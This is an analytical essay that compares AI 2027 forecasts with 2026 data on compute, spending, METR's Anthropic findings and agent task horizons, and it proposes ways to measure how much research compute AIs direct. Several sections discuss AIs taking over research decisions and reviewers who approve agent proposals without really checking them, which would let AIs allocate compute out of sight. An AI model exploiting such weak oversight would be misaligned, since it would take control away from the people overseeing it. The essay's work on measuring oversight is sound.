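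The project then combined fifteen predictions into a headline figure of about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ largely because seven of the fifteen predictions concern compute. If those seven averaged 95%, for example, the other eight would have to average below 60% to give an overall mean of 75%.

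AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because it is less sure what a given amount of compute will achieve than how much compute there will be. The reason is sensible, but the choice changes the dates a lot. The table below recalculates the scenario's dates from April 2025 onward at several constant paces.

| Pace | AIs choose the experiments (June 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (December 2027 in the scenario) |
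|---|---|---|
| 58% | January 2029 | November 2029 |
| 65% | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 75% | March 2028 | November 2028 |
| 84% | November 2027 | June 2028 |
| 90% | September 2027 | April 2028 |

These dates are calculated by assuming a constant pace. The scenario speeds up in 2027 because AIs accelerate their own development, so the calculation is a poor guide if that acceleration arrives early, late or not at all. The project also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved its own stretched dates about half a year to a year later.

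### What changed by August and November

In August 2026, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, again depending on the metrics and how they were combined, and used 75% as its working figure. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up since February, because the forecasters had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very slow SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly done well. They also left out the compute budget of the leading Chinese company because they had too little data on it.

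The largest miss was on public attention to AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen showed no increase, though they suspect it was a bad measure. AI also sped up software research far less than predicted, partly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting point. By the end of 2025, they estimated that the speed-up was only about as large as they had originally assumed for the beginning of AI 2027. Measured progress was therefore close to zero, even if AIs had become more useful.

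In November, the same metric seemed to be ahead of AI 2027. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration from METR's investigation of Anthropic and calculated that this was five months ahead. A cruder conversion gives a lead of perhaps two months. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithmic progress to be about 2.4 times as fast. The scenario predicts a multiple of 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

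Either way, the result depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3-fold to 3-fold. METR thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it had lasted. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but thinks it is hard to say by exactly how much. He also defends the company's redactions to the report, saying the details could help others go faster.

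The explanation seems to be different at OpenAI. Its measure of how well its models predict the next token of unseen text improved much faster in 2026 than before. The company attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AIs have contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. AI could therefore account for most of the speedup at one leading company but not at another.

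Some of the scenario's descriptions have also been wrong. China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, as far as the forecasters could tell, and they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached the predicted security level. The scenario's six-month capability gap between Chinese and American models was close to the actual gap of roughly seven months.

The scenario also overestimated the leading company's advantage, an error that matters more for control of compute. It gives that company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but in February the forecasters put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. A smaller lead makes it riskier to hold back the best model, as the scenario's company does in 2027. Anthropic has nevertheless kept some models internal. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and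 October 2026.

### Compute and spending in 2026

Dean forecast that in 2026 the leading company would have 4 million H100e on average, earn $45 billion, and spend $30 billion on compute according to one of the supplement's tables or $40 billion according to the other. No single company is the obvious comparison, because OpenAI had the most compute of the companies that only develop AI, but Anthropic's accounts give better evidence on revenue.

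Epoch AI used the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that the company had computing power equal to about 400,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In May 2026, it expected roughly fourfold growth again, to about 6.8 million by the end of the year. A company growing at a constant rate from 1.7 million to 6.8 million would average about 3.7 million over the year, 8% less than Dean's figure.

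| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Best estimate | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute, 2025 | 1 million H100e | 0.9 million (OpenAI) | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Average compute, 2026 | 4 million H100e | 3.7 million (OpenAI) | Epoch AI's expectation of fourfold growth |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $12.5 or $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) | Press reports |
| Compute spending, 2026 | $30 or $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI) | Testimony by OpenAI's president |
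| Compute spending, 2026 | $30 or $40 billion | about $29 billion (Anthropic) | Nine months of accounts, extended to a year |
| Revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | about $50 billion (Anthropic) | Nine months of accounts, extended to a year |

The averages and extended figures were calculated from these sources. The 2026 compute comparison is between two forecasts, since Epoch AI's expectation rests partly on outside projections that OpenAI will have five to six gigawatts by December. The 2025 figures are a firmer test, and they also favour Dean.

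Brockman's $50 billion is planned spending. Spread over 3.7 million H100e, it comes to about $13,500 each for the year, compared with $7,500 to $10,000 in the supplement. Epoch AI reports that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. OpenAI therefore seems to be paying more than Dean expected for roughly the expected amount of compute.

Revenue comparisons are easy to get wrong because companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, the company earned only about $4.4 billion in those three months. According to press reports, the run rate was close to $45 billion by May, but Dean's $45 billion forecast was for revenue earned over the whole year.

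Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's report on its prospectus, so it needs another $11.8 billion in the fourth quarter to match the forecast of $45 billion. The prospectus figures imply that it earned about $17 billion in the third quarter alone, so it will beat the forecast unless sales collapse.

Dean's projections of the world's total AI compute have also been roughly accurate. The supplement projected 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running.

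But a company can match the forecast for total compute without matching the forecast for how that compute is used. Dean expected the leading company to use 68% of its compute for research in 2025, but OpenAI used roughly half. Anthropic used at least 66% in the first half of 2026, much closer to the 70% that Dean forecast for that year. In the supplement, the leading company also finishes a training run in February 2026 with four times the compute of its previous one. At about that time, the AI Futures Project forecasters' best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were extremely unsure, because companies no longer disclose how much compute their training runs use.

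### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's reported monitoring rate is up to about a fifth of the activity it checks, compared with a twentieth under Dean's rule. The higher figure comes from Irtafax's account of OpenAI's statements, which is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own pages would be. It may also describe only the most closely watched work.

The difference matters less for the scenario than it first appears, because Dean's own table stops following the rule in 2027.

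| Share of the leading company's compute | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers and running research agents | 32% | 26% | 19% |
| Monitoring at a twentieth of that | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Monitoring in Dean's table | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Monitoring at a fifth of that | 6.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

If one-fifth is the right rate for all this activity, the supplement's figure for 2026 is too low by more than four percentage points, or about 180,000 of its 4 million H100e. Its 4% for the end of 2027 is almost exactly what the higher rate would require. The upper bound of 83% for compute directed by AIs therefore still holds after the correction. A company that checks every agent closely would spend more than the rule implies, but still far less than it spends on experiments.

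### Naam's case against the task-length forecasts

In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that compute is on schedule but AIs are falling behind in the work they do with it. Using data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to agents, he estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

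Forecasters often estimate a model's time horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the past relationship between that score and results on METR's tests. Naam calculates that this method gives about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. He estimates that the original AI 2027 forecast was more than 100 times too high.

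A 33-fold gap alone would delay the forecast events by only about 20 months if task length doubles every four months, since closing it takes about five doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 implies. Google has published data for only one period, so the evidence about growth comes from OpenAI alone.

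OpenAI's success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks allow a rough check. The next table shows the results of fitting an S-shaped curve to those two rates in March and again in October.

| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | More than a year and a half |

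The lower row is fragile because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to, but it matches Naam's level for OpenAI and his claim of slow growth. The upper row is much closer to METR's recent trend. On these numbers, agents have quickly improved at long tasks but have been slow to become dependable on short ones.

The relevant row depends on what a company wants from its agents. An agent that succeeds half the time may speed up research a great deal if the company can easily discard its failures. But a company that wants agents to commit chips without asking anyone needs them to be dependable. Naam's data is therefore stronger evidence against an early rise in the compute that AIs control than against fast research.

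### Benchmark tasks and requested work

METR and others had described much of this gap before Naam wrote. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explained that it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which makes its tasks an unusual sample of work. Horizons also differ so much between fields that no single number can fit every job. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

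The two kinds of measurement also use different human baselines. METR times a generally skilled programmer, while the natural comparison at a company is with a researcher who knows the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps of 33 and 41 would shrink to about three and four.

Real requests can also fail for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to complete. Agents would then have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and the measured horizon would be very short even if they handled long, clear tasks well. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how many requests were impossible to complete.

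Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a smaller gap. It finds that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and that the difference doesn't seem to be growing quickly. These horizons appear to be for 50% success, which could explain much of the disagreement with Naam. AI companies also have plenty of software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and on those the same analysis puts horizons about 20 times longer than METR's.

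METR's measurements of the strongest models are also very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally, but she concluded that her January forecasts for software engineering had been too cautious. Multiples such as 33 are uncertain too, because the benchmark figure used to calculate them could be wrong by a factor of several.

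The AI Futures Project had already stopped relying mainly on time horizons by August, and its November forecasts depend more on METR's finding at Anthropic. Naam has no comparable data for that finding and replies that Anthropic should publish some. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration, but spending on experiments, staff and data could still have contributed.

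Naam's critique is strongest against forecasts that equate a benchmark horizon with the length of job a company can safely hand over to an AI. It is weaker against the claim that AIs are already accelerating research, because they can do so even when people check and repair much of their work.

### What a correct compute forecast shows about AI control

Someone who thought AIs would never run a research department could have reached Dean's forecast of 4 million H100e by extending the trends in chip production and investment. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence of Dean's knowledge of the chip industry but weak evidence about who will control the chips.

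Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to AIs directing most of a leading company's research compute by 2028. They also think compute has a 90% chance of being on schedule in 2026 if that is going to happen, and a 70% chance if it isn't. If they learn that compute is on schedule, they should raise their estimate from 30% to about 36%. If they thought compute was equally likely to be on schedule in both cases, their estimate should stay at 30%.

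Actual growth in compute and revenue leaves it possible for the leading company to run hundreds of thousands of fast agents in 2027, as in the scenario, and still have enough chips for the agents' experiments. Compute would count more heavily against the scenario if the company had only a million H100e in 2026 and couldn't raise money for more, because it then couldn't do both.

Evidence about AI progress is more directly relevant to control, but it is mixed. METR's estimate for Anthropic is ahead of the scenario, while OpenAI's agents appear to be much less dependable than the scenario predicted. Neither finding measures how much authority AIs have, and people at Anthropic kept that authority even as its models improved faster.

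That doesn't count against AI 2027 yet. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AIs would be choosing most experiments by about March 2028 and making most research decisions by about July 2028. People could therefore still be making the main research decisions throughout 2027 even if the scenario has the order of events right.

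## Which measurements would tell the forecasts apart

A leading AI company could settle much of the argument about control by publishing the share of its experiment compute that agents launch without a person's approval, but none has done so. Several other measurements are less direct, though the forecasts imply quite different values for some of them by the end of 2027.

### What each view implies for the end of 2027

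The table compares AI 2027's racing ending with two alternatives. In one, events happen in the same order but at three quarters of the pace, so the end of 2027 resembles the scenario's April 2027. In the other, people keep making most decisions about compute, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests. P marks a value Dean published, and I marks an inference.

| Indicator | AI 2027 on schedule | AI 2027 at three quarters of the pace | People keep deciding |
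|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that runs research agents | 6% (P) | 6% (I) | 2% to 15% (I) |
| Compute for experiments | 35% (P) | 14% to 21% (I) | 5% to 30% (I) |
| Compute for external deployment | 13% (P) | 19% to 20% (I) | 25% to 50% (I) |
| Experiment compute launched without a person's approval | Over 90% (I) | 20% to 50% (I) | Under 20%, all in small runs (I) |
| Successful week-long tasks in which a person stepped in | Under 10% (I) | About half (I) | Nearly all (I) |
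| Agents' output that is high-level planning | Perhaps 5% (I) | 1% to 3% (I) | 1% or less (I) |
| Largest budget an agent may commit alone | $50 million or more (I) | About $1 million (I) | Under $200,000 (I) |

The inferred values are rough, and no forecaster has endorsed them. The compute shares in the middle column are Dean's figures for the first half of 2027. The $50 million is based on the cost of experiments in AI 2027, about $16 billion in the last quarter of 2027. An agent that ran 1% of those experiments for a month would commit about $50 million. The $200,000 is the highest threshold in the earlier example of when a human review pays for itself.

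In its November forecasts, the AI Futures Project expects AIs to match the best human researchers in 2027, which fits the first column. But the forecasts leave open how much authority companies will give those AIs, so they don't fit neatly into any column.

### Why spending on agents tells the least

A company could use 6% of its compute to run agents under any of the three views. In AI 2027, the share stays at 6% while control passes to the AIs. Spending on agents still rises from about $1.2 billion in the first quarter to $2.7 billion in the last, because the company's total spending more than doubles. A company where people approved every run could report the same rise.

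Spending on agents is nevertheless one of the most visible figures, probably because a company can meter it easily. Code is also easy to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output there, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Even if he is right, researchers could get twice as much done while still choosing every experiment.

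Surveys of how much staff like their agents have the same limitation, because people can be very attached to an assistant that controls no budget. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

### Estimating the share of compute that agents use

The share itself isn't public, but outsiders can estimate it for OpenAI:

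```
Share = researchers × mean daily use × days × (cost ÷ list price)
        ÷ annual compute spending
```

The hardest input to find is mean use per researcher. For October, OpenAI gives only the median ($2,400 per researcher a day at list prices) and the 90th percentile ($23,000). Total use is the number of researchers times the mean. The median can't replace the mean in that calculation, because if the heaviest user used ten times as much, total use would rise but the median wouldn't change.

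The two published figures do set a floor for the mean. A tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 a day and another 40% use at least $2,400, so the mean is at least $3,300 even if everyone else uses nothing. There is no ceiling. If use follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern in which a few people account for much of the total, the mean is:

```
σ    = ln(23,000 / 2,400) / 1.28  ≈ 1.76
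mean = 2,400 × e^(σ²/2)           ≈ $11,400
```

That is almost five times the median. The median also understates growth. The September figures in TechRadar, $1,500 and $11,000, imply a mean of about $5,000 on the same assumption, so the mean would have more than doubled in a month when the median rose by 62%.

The other inputs are partly guesses:

- **Researchers:** OpenAI doesn't give the size of its research organisation, and its definition of a researcher includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Dean assumed 1,000 employees for a rough check on 2024, so 1,000 to 3,000 seems a reasonable range.
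- **Days:** The right number is about 250 if the daily figures describe working days, and 365 if they are averages over the whole week.
- **Cost as a share of list price:** Anthropic's revenue of $6.84 per dollar spent on serving customers suggests about 15%. OpenAI's 2024 figures, about $2 billion of inference against $4 billion of revenue, suggest 50%.
- **Compute spending:** OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

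| Case | Researchers | Daily use | Days | Cost ÷ list price | Annual cost | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | $3,300 | 250 | 15% | $0.12 billion | 0.2% |
| Central | 2,000 | $11,400 | 300 | 30% | $2.1 billion | 4% |
| Central, with the median in place of the mean | 2,000 | $2,400 | 300 | 30% | $0.4 billion | 0.9% |
| High | 3,000 | $11,400 | 365 | 50% | $6.2 billion | 12% |

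The high case is 50 times the low one, and a few extremely heavy users could push the share even higher. The central estimate of 4% matches Dean's figure for 2026, but it is far too rough to confirm that figure.

The 4% estimate also applies October's use to the whole year. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use is near zero through February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. If use stayed at October's level for the rest of the year, the median would average about $800 over the year, a third of its October value. If the mean followed the same path, agents' share for all of 2026 would be closer to 1.4%. Even for October, 4% is probably somewhat high, because OpenAI's compute was growing quickly and its spending by then was presumably above its average for the year.

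OpenAI's reported agent running time could narrow the range. In October, agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. An hour of agent time would cost about $250 at list prices if the mean is $11,400, and about $70 if it is $3,300. Someone who knew how many tokens OpenAI's agents typically use in an hour could tell which is closer. OpenAI could make this calculation unnecessary by publishing the share of research compute that went to internal coding before the 100-fold rise it reported.

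### Which indicators would move first

Human help with long tasks would probably fall first, because agents can need less help long before anyone gives them a budget. Researchers may already need less help from one another. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. It also reports fewer technical support requests in one of its main internal channels.

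The largest budget an agent may commit would rise next, probably in steps as agents proved reliable with small runs. The share of experiment compute launched without approval would follow, perhaps very suddenly, because it depends on the same rules as the budget limit.

The split of compute between experiments and customers could change earlier or later than any of these. Managers can move chips from customers to research without giving agents any new authority, and Anthropic's managers seem to have done so already. The planning share may hardly change, because decisions about budgets take up little text.

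### What would refute each view

If people at the leading company still approve most experiment compute at the end of 2027, AI 2027's schedule is wrong, though a slower version of the forecast could still be right. If AIs were clearly better than top researchers at choosing experiments for a year or more, and closely competing companies still made them wait for human approval, AI 2027's explanation of why people hand over control would be in doubt.

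At three quarters of the scenario's pace, AIs would be making most research decisions by about July 2028. This slower forecast would also be wrong if agents still couldn't launch more than small runs at the end of 2028. It would be too slow if agents were choosing most experiments by the summer of 2027.

The forecast that people will keep deciding how to use compute and money would be wrong if a leading company let AIs divide a large part of its research budget between projects for many months. A short trial wouldn't disprove the forecast, because the company might end it after the first expensive mistake.

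Tests of research judgement could show earlier whether the reasons behind these views hold. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one such test by a Princeton-based team. The team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within a day and left more than half of their budget for running models unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use it. Agents that use a few thousand dollars this badly are a poor choice to run a research programme.

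Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. But a repeat in 2027 would be informative. If agents started to produce work that the original authors accepted, and moved money away from lines of research that weren't working, the technical argument for keeping agents away from budgets would no longer hold.

A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute supports this kind of test. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When told to assume that AIs outdid human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought that scores above human level on a benchmark of day-long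 tasks wouldn't tell them much, since many respondents already expected such scores. The sample was tiny, and the survey covered the speed of AI progress but not how much AIs would control.

METR (2026) has since proposed a measure of AIs' research ability called the "expenditure horizon". It uses problems that people have already worked hard to optimise and replaces pass or fail with a continuous score, so it can detect smaller differences between models. This would help forecasters tell when good research AIs arrive, but they would still need other evidence of what companies let those AIs do.

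### Proposals for measuring automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers. Most of the team worked at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The metrics are meant to track how far companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

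One of the metrics, the capital share, is compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. If AIs replace researchers, a company should spend relatively more on chips and less on pay. The metric is easy to calculate, but it can't separate automation from a bigger computer budget:

| Company | Compute | Staff and other costs | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 billion | $2 billion | 83% |
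| Buys twice the compute for a larger training run | $20 billion | $2 billion | 91% |
| Automates half of its other costs away | $10 billion | $1 billion | 91% |

Chan and colleagues advise using the 14 metrics together. The number of researchers, another of these metrics, would help show which change had happened. A rise in researchers' pay could also hide automation by lowering the capital share. The capital share doesn't show who chose the experiments in either case.

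Three of the other metrics come closer to measuring control. The breakdown of compute by research activity would show what share runs agents. A survey of important decisions would cover how AIs took part in setting research priorities, starting training runs and releasing models. A permission list would show which actions AIs may take and how much human approval each one needs.

Chan and colleagues consider permission lists one of the most feasible ways for a company to track oversight. But they don't include the lists among the four metrics they single out as promising for confidential reports to governments. Those four include compute distribution and the capital share. This is a serious omission for the question of who controls compute, because a government could know exactly how a company divided its chips without knowing whether anyone had to approve the division.

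None of the 14 directly measures the compute that agents direct. A company could measure it by recording, in the system that schedules jobs on its chips, who designed, launched and approved each job and how many chip-hours it used. The same records would show the share launched without approval. The designer would be the hardest to record, because people and agents often work out an experiment together.

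### Who has to disclose what

OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up the development of its successors. In September it promised to keep publishing its own figures "even without such a requirement". The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

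Securities law has produced some of the best public evidence on spending, Anthropic's prospectus, but the law can also discourage disclosure. thezvi points out that Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December 2026, which legally restricts what it can say. Investors might also sue if Anthropic published an important number that it had left out of the prospectus. Congress could compel a reluctant company to disclose information, and thezvi supports a suggestion to subpoena the full version of METR's report on Anthropic.

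Companies have gone furthest in voluntarily disclosing a measure of capability, which is how well their models predict unseen text. OpenAI published its figures even though they helped competitors see where it stood. Microsoft then reported a figure for its own model. Outsiders can compare the two companies' figures directly because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same test data, and Microsoft's model divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI's models do. Companies that wanted to compare their agents' authority would likewise need to agree on what counts as one experiment and what counts as approval.

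For now, outsiders can estimate a leading company's total compute from its data centres, and can sometimes use its accounts to estimate how that compute is split between research and serving customers. They can also read the success rates and usage figures that companies choose to publish, but they can't see approval rules, budget limits or how often reviewers reject a proposal.

METR saw far more during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. The summary that thezvi quotes lists spending on running agents over time, headcount, training compute in many areas and internal documents on autonomous research. With the agent spending and headcount figures, plus total spending, METR could have calculated agents' share of compute without guessing a mean. But the summary mentions neither approval records nor permission limits, so even this access may not have covered who decides how compute and money are used.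 The Indian Express reports that Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data.

Evaluators who work inside a company for longer could check those records. Anthropic has committed to hosting such evaluators. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish describes this as separate from METR's investigation. The evaluators would be most useful here if they didn't need the company's consent each time they published agreed totals, such as the share of compute launched without approval.

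### How the numbers could mislead

Companies' reports about themselves can be misleading even when every figure is accurate. KSL reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had also criticised an earlier report, which it thought didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

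It also matters which models a company counts. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae. A company that uses its best agents only internally could publish truthful figures about its products that reveal little about the agents doing its research.

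Definitions change too. One OpenAI report measured use in output tokens and found that median use in research was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Later reports used dollars at list prices and agent-workdays, first per human workday and then per calendar day. Each unit is reasonable, but outsiders can't combine them into one series. The dollar figures would also fall if OpenAI cut its prices, even if researchers used their agents as much as before. When a company changes a definition, it could publish one month's figures under both definitions.

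A fall in human interventions could also mean either that agents need less help or that researchers with 16 agents each have stopped checking their work. Chan and colleagues propose measuring later what proportion of the agents' work had defects, and comparing closely reviewed work with other work. If interventions and defects both fell, the agents would have improved.

Routine sign-off is the most serious problem for measuring control. If reviewers approve whatever the agents propose, AIs make nearly all the decisions, but the company's official figure for compute that AIs allocate at their own discretion is still zero.

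A company could test whether its reviewers are a real check on its agents by planting 50 flawed proposals in the review queue. If the reviewers caught 45, approval would still be a real check, but if they caught five, the agents would in practice be deciding how the company used its chips. The rejection rate alone can't settle this, because a 1% rate could mean that 1% of proposals were flawed and reviewers caught them all, or that 10% were flawed and they caught a tenth.
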